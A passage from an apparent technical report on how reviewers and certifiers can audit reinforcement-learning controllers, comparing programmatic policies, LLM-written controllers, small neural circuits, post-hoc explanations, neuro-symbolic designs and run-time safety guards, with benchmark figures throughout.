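Here d is the depth and γ is the weight given to later rewards. L_V and L_Q limit how sharply the value of a state or an action can change between similar states. c, which is below 1, is the factor by which every condition must shrink the region of states it divides. The upper bound on the loss therefore falls exponentially with depth, so deeper programs can perform better.

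The theorem offers limited reassurance at a depth of four. Its proof measures a region by its diameter, and with five concepts a single cut reduces the diameter only slightly. Four cuts that each halve a five-dimensional cube along a different dimension still leave 63% of its diameter. The theorem also applies to the best program of a given depth, which the search may not find. Its "best possible policy" is the best way to choose among the five dispatching rules, which may not produce the best schedule.

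The measured results are better evidence. The table shows how much longer, on average, each method's schedules took than the best known schedules, for four problem sizes in a standard collection.

| Jobs × machines | Best single dispatching rule | Neural network choosing among the rules | ProRL | Best of four published neural schedulers | CP-SAT solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
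| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

ProRL clearly beat the neural network that chose from the same five rules. The strongest neural schedulers, which choose operations directly, did better than ProRL on three of the four sizes.

However, ProRL trained a new program for each scheduling problem and scored it on that same problem. Training took about 22 minutes on average with 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts it took under a minute, and the resulting programs still beat the best single dispatching rule. A factory that used ProRL this way would have a new controller for every batch of orders. Meeting to approve each program would be impractical, so the factory's safety committee would have to approve the grammar and the search procedure instead. Hu and colleagues' appendix on "policy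 verification" contains a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions but no proof.

### INTERPRETER and what editing fixed

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which turns a trained neural network into a short Python program within minutes. It first removes inputs that never change, such as the position of a fixed ladder in a video game. Next, it trains a decision tree to imitate the network, using DAgger or Q-DAgger. Each test in the tree can use a single input or the difference between any two, such as the player's height minus the ball's. INTERPRETER then writes the tree as if-else statements and merges branches that lead to the same action.

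With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. The programs needed to test differences between inputs to do well on the games, because trees that tested only single inputs scored far below the networks.

Kohler and colleagues then edited several programs by hand:

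- In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for each diver it collects. The network and its copy therefore concentrated on shooting enemies. One added condition, which sends the submarine up when there is a diver, raised the share of runs with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.
- In Pong, one of the program's six conditions used the opponent's height, which almost always matches the ball's. The program would have gone wrong against an opponent that stood still after hitting the ball. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's prevented this without any retraining or loss in the original game.
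- In Tennis, no single program matched the network. Kohler and colleagues trained one program for each side of the net and joined them with a condition that selects the right one. The combination did better than a single program of the same total size.

Even a one-line edit needs new tests. In the Seaquest edit, the added condition comes first, so when it holds, the submarine goes up regardless of the later rules about sharks.

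### Changing one clause

Suppose a committee will approve a cruise controller only if it never accelerates at gaps under 10 metres. If the controller is a program, its developer can add one line just before the output that replaces any positive acceleration with zero when the gap is under 10 metres. A reviewer can confirm within a minute that no later line changes the result. At gaps of 10 metres or more, the program chooses the same action as before. A standard file comparison shows that nothing else in the code has changed.

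The developer of a neural network can put the same line after the network as a run-time guard. This is better than retraining the network with a penalty for accelerating at short gaps, because retraining may change its actions in any state. A guard works when the committee wants to forbid an output, but it does not help when the fault lies in how the controller reaches its decision, as with the Pong program's reliance on its opponent. In a program, someone can correct the faulty condition directly.

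The committee can reasonably skip rereading the unchanged lines, but even a small edit needs new test runs because of the feedback loop.

### Controllers written by language models

A language model can write a controller as ordinary code, and the finished program runs without the model. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of the objects in a game and had it write a controller. The model then looked at the resulting play and revised the code, producing 20 versions per run. Its first Pong programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle arrived late. One revision aimed at where the ball would be five time steps later and halved the tolerance, which raised the score from −8 to 18 out of a possible 21.

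The programs outscored neural networks trained with PPO for 20 million steps in three of six Atari games and scored lower in the other three. These scores come from the best single game in each run, so they overstate how well a method with variable results usually does. In 72% of games, the current program did worse than the best one so far, so the latest version is often not the one to submit.

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 200 calls to GPT-4o to produce a 59-line program for Lunar Lander. The program landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a network trained with PPO, but its average reward was lower (144 against 214) and its failures were more abrupt. Guo and colleagues scored each candidate program on ten landings, so the difference in success rate may amount to a single landing.

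Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its constants. Bosio and colleagues therefore had a small language model write the code and a separate optimiser tune the constants. Compared with using the model alone, this raised a simulated four-legged robot's score from 62 to 181 and a pendulum's from 533 to 591. All five programs they print have fewer than 35 lines.

Results on walking robots are weaker. Ahmed and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write 14 readable features, such as the robot's posture and forward speed, and then used ARS to fit a linear rule to them. Their rule scored 3,959 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, while Mania and colleagues' linear rule scored 5,024 using the raw measurements, although the amount of training differed. The humanoid earned 473 points mainly by staying upright, and ended up 0.44 metres behind where it started.

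### What a reviewer still has to check

The reviewer of such a program gets named variables, visible thresholds and comments that explain each step. All of these can be wrong, because neither a language model nor an optimiser has to make the text match the behaviour to get a good score. The programs printed by Ahmed and colleagues and by Bosio and colleagues contain several examples:

| Controller | What a quick reading suggests | What the code does |
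|---|---|---|
| Pong | A comment describes predicting the ball's position about 10 steps ahead | It predicts 5 steps ahead |
| Flappy Bird | The bird's vertical speed affects three late decisions | In all three, the bird does nothing whatever its speed |
| Ball in cup | The cup moves only if it is far enough from the ball | The condition is always true, because it asks whether a distance exceeds a negative number |
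| Running robot | The variable "vel" holds velocities | It holds positions, according to the function's own description |
| Four-legged robot | There are three sets of joint commands for different degrees of tilt | Only the first ever runs, because its threshold for uprightness is 1.131 and the measure cannot exceed 1 |

These programs worked in tests despite such errors. But if a committee asked for gentler joint commands in the second or third set, the change would not affect how the four-legged robot moves. To notice this, a reviewer has to know the possible range of each input, which is not given in the code.

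Calls to other code also need checking. The program for the four-legged robot calls a random number generator to add noise to its actions, so the same state can lead to different actions, and an investigator can't replay a run exactly without the generator's settings. Ahmed and colleagues warn the language model against importing modules that don't exist. Code that does this loads normally but fails at every step, and the surrounding software silently substitutes a default action, so a reviewer would be reading a program that never controls anything.

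*RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which language models write robot programs that call a shared library of skills, such as grasping. Improving the library while keeping the original control loop raised successful trials from 71 to 135 out of 180. An approval that covers the main program but not its library therefore leaves out much of what determines the robot's behaviour. The system also writes new programs for each task while in use, so a committee has no finished controller to approve beforehand.

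Liu and colleagues have a useful way of managing changes to the library. A coding agent adds each proposed change with a switch that is off by default. The change must pass tests, and with the switch off, the code must behave exactly as the previous version did. People then decide which switches to turn on. In one round, they accepted 41 of 55 changes.

### Where reading breaks down

Length is the most obvious obstacle, because a reviewer of a long program has to remember which earlier conditions failed and where the code last changed each variable. Automatically extracted programs also contain comparisons that mean little. INTERPRETER's Seaquest program, for example, subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical one. Kohler and colleagues also used INTERPRETER to copy an expert's simple timetable for fertilising maize. The resulting program is short and always chose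 the same amount as the expert, but it is much harder to understand than the timetable because one of its conditions subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen.

Loops make the number of steps depend on the input. The Flappy Bird program uses two nested loops to find which pipes form the next gap, so a reader has to work through a list of pipes before reaching the decision. Loops over a fixed list always end, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. ProRL and INTERPRETER avoid the problem by producing programs without loops. Stored values also make a program harder to follow, because a controller that keeps values between steps can respond differently to identical measurements. Ahmed and colleagues allow stored values in the code for their walking robots.

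Formulas can be opaque even when they are very short. Consider this cruise-control rule:

acceleration = sin(gap × e^(speed/10))

At 20 metres per second, adding 43 centimetres to the gap turns any acceleration into equally strong braking. At 30 metres per second, 16 centimetres is enough. A reader can work out any single action with a pocket calculator but cannot tell what the car will do over the next few seconds. Kohler and colleagues reproduce a real example, a Pong controller produced by another method. It combines the positions of the ball and both paddles at four moments into long weighted sums, raises the sums to powers and adds the results to score each action. The whole controller fits on a page with every weight visible, but the powers mix the inputs so thoroughly that no single weight has a meaning of its own.

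## Neural network controllers and explanations of them

A neural network is as hard to read as that Pong formula and usually much larger, so developers often submit an explanation along with the weights. The review body must then decide how much to rely on that explanation.

### A cruise controller with two neurons

Each neuron in an MLP computes one weighted sum and applies the nonlinear function to it. A common function, ReLU, keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such neurons are enough to control a car's speed. In the example below, d is the actual gap minus the desired gap, in metres, and v is the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own speed, in metres per second.

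- neuron 1 = max(0, d + 0.2v + 3)
- neuron 2 = max(0, 0.5d − 0.3v + 1)
- acceleration = neuron 1 − neuron 2 − 2

If the car is 2 metres too close and the car ahead is 1 metre per second slower, neuron 1 gives 0.8 and neuron 2 gives 0.3. The acceleration is 0.8 − 0.3 − 2 = −1.5, the same as the cruise-control formula gave in this situation.

The weights are a poor guide to why the car brakes. The output of neuron 2 grows with the gap, and the network subtracts it, so this neuron alone would make the car brake harder the more room it has. Neuron 2 makes sense only together with neuron 1, which has a larger weight for the gap. The size of a weight is not very informative either, because a developer could multiply every number in neuron 2 by ten and subtract only a tenth of its output, and the car would drive exactly as before.

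With only two neurons, a reviewer can still understand the controller by working through every case:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | Above zero | 0.5d + 0.5v |
| Above zero | Zero | d + 0.2v + 1 |
| Zero | Above zero | −0.5d + 0.3v − 3 |
| Zero | Zero | −2 |

The first row is the cruise-control formula with both gains at 0.5. The third row has a dangerous fault, because −0.5d means the car brakes less as it gets closer. If it is approaching the car ahead at 10 metres per second, it brakes at 5 metres per second squared when it is 2 metres too close, but at only 3 when it is 6 metres too close and 2 when it is 8 metres too close. The reviewer cannot see this fault in the weights without multiplying out the cases.

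Each extra ReLU neuron can double the number of cases. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 3 × 10³⁸, although most of them can't occur. If the network uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, there are no separate cases to list. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that people struggle to grasp even a few interacting terms as a whole.

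### Why designers still choose networks

The strongest reason to use a neural network is that the controller has to work from raw images. A small colour image of 200 by 100 pixels contains 60,000 numbers, and no single number shows whether a pedestrian is present. Decision trees and linear rules would both have trouble working from individual pixels. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the image, so the same filter can respond to a leg or a wheel wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses. The network learns from examples that the developer supplies, so the developer doesn't have to define what a pedestrian looks like.

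Networks also handle many inputs and smooth, curved relationships well. A network can closely fit the curve of braking against closing speed, which a tree with a fixed action at each leaf can only approximate in steps. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, the SAC network scored more than twice as much as Mania and colleagues' linear rule.

The case for a network is weaker when the inputs are few and already named. On Lunar Lander, Paleja and colleagues' tree matched a network with over 400 times as many parameters. A review body can reasonably ask a developer why a task like this needs a network.

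### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

Some researchers have tried to keep the network but make it small enough to study neuron by neuron. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a brain-inspired controller that keeps a car in its lane with 19 control neurons and 253 connections. A convolutional network turns each camera image into 32 features, which the 19 neurons turn into a steering command. The system learned from recordings of human driving.

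In a neural circuit policy (NCP), 12 neurons receive the features and pass signals to six "command" neurons, which also feed one another. A single motor neuron produces the output. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, give the equation for how the activity x of one neuron changes over time:

dx/dt = g₀(e₀ − x) + Σ gⱼ S(aⱼyⱼ + bⱼ)(eⱼ − x)

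The first term pulls the neuron back towards its resting value e₀, at a rate set by g₀. Each term in the sum is one synapse. S is a sigmoid, so the synapse opens gradually as the activity yⱼ of the sending neuron changes. An open synapse pulls x towards a target value eⱼ with a strength of up to gⱼ. If the target is 0.5, the synapse raises the activity of a neuron at 0.2 and lowers the activity of one at 0.8. An auditor therefore can't always label a synapse as "steer left" or "steer right" without knowing the receiving neuron's current activity.

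The neurons also have memory, so an investigator would need a log of their activity as well as the camera image to reconstruct a decision after an accident.

The controller has only 19 neurons, but it is more complex than that sounds. Each of its 253 synapses has four adjustable numbers, about 1,000 in total. According to AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), the complete system has 75,000 trainable parameters. Nearly 99% of them are therefore in the convolutional network, although the controller's reputation for being readable comes from the 19 neurons.

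### How auditable were the neurons?

Ramin Hasani, one of the developers, told AIhub that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The evidence included plots of each neuron's activity as the car drove, which a person can compare with the steering. With 19 neurons, a person can inspect every plot, which is an advantage over a network with thousands.

A plot of a neuron's activity doesn't establish its role. In the two-neuron cruise controller, neuron 2 reduces the car's acceleration. But it becomes more active as the gap grows, and during ordinary driving the car also accelerates more as the gap grows, so the plots would suggest that neuron 2 makes the car accelerate. A reviewer would learn more by switching the neuron off and measuring how the action changes.

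Farsang and colleagues later measured how closely neurons' activity tracked the curve of the road in five networks, using a simulator built from real driving recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average correlation in summer was 0.66 for a 19-neuron NCP. It was also 0.66 when they connected all 19 neurons to one another, so the sparse wiring wasn't responsible. Wiring did matter for a simpler type of neuron, for which the correlation was 0.57 in a sparse network of 64 neurons and 0.40 in a fully connected one. However, these networks had learned to predict the curve of the road, so any that work should show some correlation.

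The sparse design had clearer benefits for driving. With moderate noise added to the camera image, the 19-neuron NCP never left the road in 125 summer runs and 125 winter runs, while the fully connected network of 64 simpler neurons left it in 9% of summer runs and 6% of winter runs. Doubling the noise made the NCP leave the road in 11% of summer runs.

The convolutional network is the largest gap in the audit. Its 32 features have no names, and if it responds to a shadow as it would to the edge of the road, the 19 neurons will steer by the shadow. Farsang and colleagues examined it with saliency maps, which trace strong signals in the deepest layers back to pixels. In summer the highlighted pixels lay mainly on the road, and in winter along its edges. A reviewer who knew this would want tests on roads with snow over the edges. The maps show where in the image the relevant information is,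 but not what the network computes from it.

### Labelling neurons with rules

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, tried to give each neuron a readable label. They ran a trained controller and recorded each neuron's activity together with quantities people understand, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from those quantities. Each path through the tree became a rule, such as "the car is right of centre and pointing left". They also trained a second model to infer the rule from the neuron's activity, so that the label would be available during operation even if those quantities were not.

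Some labels were informative. In a network controlling HalfCheetah, one neuron followed the phases of the robot's stride. Another was most active when a foot touched down too early or the body began to flip forwards, so an engineer could use it as an alarm. Among six types of small network, NCPs generally had the shortest and most distinct labels. For HalfCheetah, an NCP neuron needed about four rules on average, compared with between five and six for neurons in the other networks.

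Still, the NCP was far from having a separate neuron for each behaviour. Wang and colleagues calculated how much more information the best neuron gives about a behaviour than the next best one does. A score near 1 would mean that each behaviour has its own neuron. The NCP scored 0.39 for driving and 0.22 for HalfCheetah, higher than every other network.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for an audit. Their rules describe a single instant, although many of the neurons have memory, and the rules can use only quantities that people chose. If a neuron responds to shadows but the chosen quantities are only position and heading, the tree will still produce a rule about position and heading. That rule may even fit the recordings well if the shadows usually fell on the same side of the road.

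### Reading one controller and running another

Rules attached to neurons, like most other accounts of networks, are post-hoc explanations. Rudin's objection therefore applies to them, because the reviewer reads the explanation while the network controls the machine. Fidelity is the extent to which the two agree. Developers can measure a surrogate's fidelity as the share of test states in which it chooses the same action as the controller. For a graded action such as acceleration, they also have to state how large a difference still counts as agreement.

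A developer might use the cruise-control formula as a surrogate for the two-neuron network. The two agree exactly whenever both neurons are above zero, which includes ordinary driving with a nearly correct gap and similar speeds. If 99.9% of the recorded driving is like this, the developer can truthfully report a fidelity of at least 99.9%. But when the car is 6 metres too close to the one ahead and approaching it at 10 metres per second, the formula brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the network at only 3, so a committee that approved the car based on the formula would believe it was safer than it is.

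A reviewer should therefore request separate fidelity figures for short gaps and high closing speeds. A surrogate with high fidelity in both cases could replace the network, as a distilled tree could.

### Explaining one decision

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a single decision. The simplest kind measures how much the action changes when an input changes slightly. When both neurons of the cruise controller are above zero, the gap and the speed difference each score 0.5. When the car is 10 metres too close and approaching at 1 metre per second, both neurons are at zero, so a small change in either input has no effect and both scores are zero. An expert would recognise this as a fault, since the gap should matter a great deal then, but a less careful reader might conclude that the situation was harmless.

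LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear rule to the controller's actions at random points near the state being explained. Mern and colleagues warn that small variations in these points can produce drastically different rules. This would happen with the two-neuron network at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, where it brakes hardest when the car is 1 metre too close and less hard when the car is closer or farther away. Depending on how the points are split between the two sides of that peak, extra room could reduce braking, increase it or make no difference under the fitted rule.

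Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights different parts of its input, have a similar weakness. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) notes that attention does not necessarily match the evidence a driving system used, especially in systems with many components. The paper instead tests how different parts of the camera images affect the planned path, then uses patterns in the results to estimate the risk of a planning error. Such attributions can be useful for this even if nobody accepts them as full explanations.

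Mern and colleagues explain a policy by showing what it will probably do next. Starting from the current state, their software simulates many runs and groups them by the action the policy takes at each step. The result is a tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions, each with its probability and examples of the states that lead to it. The software adds branches until the tree reaches the user's fidelity target or size limit.

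The tree can also restrict the controller by letting the network choose only among the actions on the tree's next branches, so that it cannot depart from the plan the person has read. The explanation then largely matches what the running system does, but the restriction sometimes blocks the action the network would otherwise choose. The restriction guarantees that the actions follow the plan, but whether they have the consequences the plan predicts still depends on how accurate the simulator is. The software also has to build a new tree whenever the old one runs out, so the method suits an analyst who approves each plan before it starts better than a regulator who approves a controller once.

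### Explanations produced while driving

Several driving systems now generate explanations as they run. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Nature*. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted it into the middle of a neural network that plans the car's path. CW-Net converts the planner's internal signals into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must use to choose a path. CW-Net learned the concepts from 130 million labelled driving scenes.

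The concepts on the display help determine the car's path. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an account of the project, Motional engineer Tomov (2026) calls the explanations "causally faithful" for this reason. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

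In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. The display showed that the planner was ignoring the cyclist. Its planned path would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system was stopping the car. After learning this, the driver became more cautious around cyclists. A record of successful stops would have hidden the planner's fault, so this case is one of the better arguments for using explanations in testing.

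CW-Net answers Rudin's objection only for a car that runs with it. The researchers trained the modified planner to imitate the original, and Tomov reports that its driving performance was within 1% of leading planners. Planners with similar scores can still make different decisions, as Liu's eight networks showed. If a manufacturer tested with CW-Net and then sold cars with the original planner, the explanations would again describe a different controller from the one in the car. Even with CW-Net installed, the step from sensor data to "stopped vehicle" is still unreadable, and the phantom vehicle shows this step can fail. The tests also used an experimental planner with known gaps.

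Other systems produce explanations in sentences, which are easier to read but harder to tie to the car's actions. *GridDriver* (2026) describes a language model that produces a path and a written explanation together. The paper reports that changing the language influenced the path, but that problems remained in connecting the text to what the cameras showed and in keeping the reasoning consistent.

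*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes five checks on such explanations, which the developers use to reward the model in training:

1. Does the description of the scene match the camera image?
2. Does the stated reason follow from that description?
3. Does the chosen manoeuvre fit the reason?
4. Does the planned path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path match what the reason claims about the car's motion?

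An auditor could run the same checks on a driving log. A failure would show the explanation was wrong, but passing all five wouldn't prove that it guided the car. The model could produce a sensible sentence and a sensible path from the same image without using one to work out the other.

A developer can make the text affect the driving, although this doesn't always improve it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a language model writes a list of facts about the scene, and explicit rules remove or shorten any proposed path that conflicts with those facts. An auditor can trace each intervention to a stated fact. One rule limits how far the car may go according to the free distance ahead. It helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing and made results worse where the planner was doing well.

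### What certification experts expect

In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked 15 experts in AI, explainable AI (XAI), certification or a combination of these whether explanations could help to certify AI systems. The experts had found explanations useful during development for spotting errors and biases, checking whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understanding the data, but they expected explanations to be much less useful in certification.

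One reason is that certifiers, as two of the experts pointed out, check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard and generally assume that the evidence itself is correct. But an explanation may be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest, and a dishonest manufacturer can make established methods produce almost any explanation. Certifiers would therefore have to examine how the manufacturer generated each explanation, which would require considerable expertise in AI.

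Almost all the experts also agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) states that without accepted measures, an auditor has no basis for rejecting any explanation. Different methods can explain the same decision differently, and some give different results each time they run. Several experts used SHAP, a popular attribution method, because it was free and easy to apply, although they doubted its reliability. They also found little research on explanations for time series, the form most controllers' sensor data takes.

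One expert with a background in neuroscience thought the only true explanation of a network's decision is the complete calculation from input to output, which is visible to anyone but may be too long to understand. The expert saw other explanations as at best justifications, like the reasons people give after acting on intuition.

The experts disagreed about the role explanations should play in certification. Some thought it would be only a minor one because certifiers can rely on other measures, such as minimum performance. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, wanted to include them as one small piece of evidence alongside tests and formal proofs. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, already gives this approach some support. As Fresz and colleagues describe it, the standard recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data, and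 developers can make the result a condition for passing validation. *Explainable AI* (2026) goes further and calls explainability "a core scientific instrument" for certification, on the grounds that performance alone reveals little about when and why a system will fail. The cyclist test supports that argument but doesn't show how to check whether an explanation is correct.

The interviews are a limited guide to what certifiers will do. Fresz and colleagues recruited the experts from their own professional networks, and all of the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The study omits their employers to protect their identities, so readers can't tell how many had the authority to approve a product. Fresz and colleagues argue that further interviews with similar experts would have added little because the opinions converged, but people from the same circles may be more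 likely to agree.

The interviews took place between January and March 2024, before most of the recent regulatory decisions. One expert suspected that certifiers would have to move from applying fixed safety thresholds towards asking whether a system reduces injuries overall. Two years later, RDW's comparison of Teslas with and without FSD Supervised fits that prediction quite well.

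## Controllers that combine neural networks with readable parts

A developer who needs a neural network for some tasks, such as interpreting camera images, can still use human-readable rules for the rest. How much this helps a reviewer depends on where in the controller those rules are used.

| Position of the readable part | What goes in | What comes out | What a reviewer can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
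| After the network | Named quantities that the network extracts, such as the distance to an obstacle | The action | The rules, provided the quantities are right |
| Above the network | The task and a description of the situation | A choice among learned skills, such as "overtake" | The order of the steps, but not how the network carries them out |
| Beside the network | Named quantities for the rules, raw images for the network | A weighted mix of two decisions | The rules, and the weighting if it is readable too |
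| Behind the network | The network's proposed action and sensor readings | The same action or a safer one | A limit that the whole machine keeps |

Saulières lists 20 works on two-level controllers, in which a high-level policy chooses among learned skills. Twelve of these works aim at interpretability. In three, planning software writes a sequence of named steps and a separately trained policy carries out each one. A reviewer could read such a plan and forbid a step such as overtaking near a school, but would still need tests to find out how the trained policy overtakes.

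### Rules that rely on a network's measurements

A reviewer can approve the rule "brake if the obstacle is nearer than 10 metres" in seconds. But if a network estimates the distance from a camera image and reports 12 metres for a pedestrian who is 9 metres away, the car doesn't brake, even though it applied the rule correctly. If the developer can show that the network's estimate is never more than 3 metres out, raising the threshold to 13 metres solves this problem. No threshold helps if the network misses the pedestrian altogether, because the rule then has no distance to compare. The reviewer therefore needs test results showing how often the network misses obstacles and how far out its distance estimates are.

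A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information must pass through before the controller acts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used several in a row to play Atari games. Their controllers, called SCoBots, work in three steps:

1. An object detector turns the last few frames into a list of objects, each with properties such as position, size and colour.
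2. Fixed, readable functions calculate relations from the list, such as the distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from these numbers.

In a skiing game, for example, a decision tree steers right when the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. The developers first trained a small neural network to choose the actions, then used VIPER to train the tree to imitate it.

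The tree for Pong showed a strategy that nobody had noticed, which was to position the paddle by comparing its height with that of the opponent's paddle, making little use of the ball's position. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the tree and conventional networks did no better than random play. Importance maps for the conventional networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would have reassured a reviewer. The researchers corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting controller could play with or without a visible opponent.

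SCoBots scored at least as well as conventional networks on all nine games tested, and better on five. However, the researchers had removed irrelevant inputs by hand and, in some games, added rewards for the intended behaviour. They also took the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the images. In a separate test, they simulated a poor detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Performance fell noticeably in only one game, but the controllers in that test chose their actions with a network, not a tree.

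The Pong fault was visible because the list of objects was accurate. If a perception network had learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, the tree would have shown a sensible rule about the ball, and the fault would have been hidden in the network.

### Logic rules and misleading labels

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, put logic rules instead of a tree after the perception step. In their system, NUDGE, perception gives each possible fact a probability, such as 0.3 for "the enemy is close". Weighted rules then turn these facts into a probability for each action. For example, one rule sends the player right if the player has no key and there is a key to the right. NUDGE finds such rules by starting with very general ones, adding one condition at a time, and keeping those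 that agree best with a trained network. It then adjusts the weights to raise the return.

A reviewer has to read the weights as well as the rules. In Loot, a game about opening chests with the right keys, NUDGE scored 5.66. With the same rules but every weight set to 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play.

The rules are easy to adapt. In one game, a fish has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. For a version where colour mattered instead of size, Delfosse and colleagues replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour". The edited rules scored 3.26, while a neural network that couldn't be edited this way scored −0.37. Both controllers received ready-made descriptions of the objects, so this comparison doesn't test perception either.

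Editing a rule can be dangerous if the quantities it uses are mislabeled. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the developer trains the perception network only on whether the car stops correctly. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that the network can then label a pedestrian as a red light without losing accuracy, because the car should stop for both. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the controller reaches the right decision through the wrong concepts.

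*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes what could happen if someone later adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians on the street. The exception is reasonable, but the network has labelled the pedestrian as a red light, so the car would drive on. A mathematical proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would have the same weakness, because it would apply only to what the network labels as a pedestrian.

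A reviewer can look for shortcuts by comparing the network's labels with human labels for the same images, including images with a pedestrian but no red light. Automatic measures can be wrong. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) shows that extending one published definition to a more varied benchmark gave a figure of 90.91% when the correct figure was 0%. The faults found with the extended definition depended on the order of entries in a configuration file.

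### Blending rules with a network

In SCoBots and NUDGE, readable rules determine every action once perception has done its work. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, let a neural network and a set of logic rules each propose probabilities for the actions, and then mix them:

probability of an action = β × network's probability + (1 − β) × rules' probability

β, the weight given to the network's output, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the rules give braking a probability of 0.9 and the network gives it 0.2. With β at 0.1, the car brakes with a probability of 0.83. With β at 0.9, that probability falls to 0.27, even though the rules haven't changed.

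In most of the experiments, β comes from a second set of readable rules. In Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey, these rules favour the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is near, and the logic rules when nothing is around. The language model GPT-4o wrote both sets of rules, and training adjusted their weights.

The table gives scores on a scale where random play earns 0 and a human player earns 100. DQN, like PPO, is a standard method for training neural networks.

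| Game | BlendRL | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 474.4 | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 |
| Seaquest | 94.7 | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 |
| Donkey Kong | 48.4 | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 |

Shindo and colleagues deliberately did not tell the language model that the player could punch monkeys, shoot enemies or jump over barrels, so the network had to learn these skills. In Seaquest, BlendRL used its rules to surface for oxygen, while networks trained with PPO kept shooting sharks and never surfaced. When the researchers removed the enemies or barrels, the PPO networks scored zero in all three games. BlendRL still earned points, though its results varied widely.

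The network leads when something dangerous is near, and the readable rules lead the rest of the time. This is awkward for a safety reviewer, who most needs to know how the controller behaves near danger and learns least about that from reading the rules.

The problem is worse if a neural network also calculates β, which Shindo and colleagues say is necessary when nobody can specify in advance which part should lead. A reviewer could then understand every logic rule without knowing whether the rules had 90% of the influence on a decision or 1%. On Kangaroo and Seaquest, readable blending rules performed better than a neural blender, so performance gave no reason to accept this problem in those games.

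A blend also can't enforce a prohibition. Suppose the rules give a forbidden action a probability of 0, but β is 0.01. If the network gives that action a probability of 1, the controller takes it in 1% of decisions, or about once every ten seconds at ten decisions a second. BlendRL's training discourages values of β near 0 or 1, to keep both parts in use. The developer can instead give full control to whichever part has the larger weight, but this changes the controller, so it needs new tests, as a soft tree does after hardening.

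### A simple controller that takes over near danger

With run-time guards, the network acts in ordinary conditions and a simple controller takes over near danger, the reverse of BlendRL's arrangement. The best-known design is Simplex, which engineers first proposed for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Simplex has a high-performance controller that nobody needs to trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one acts.

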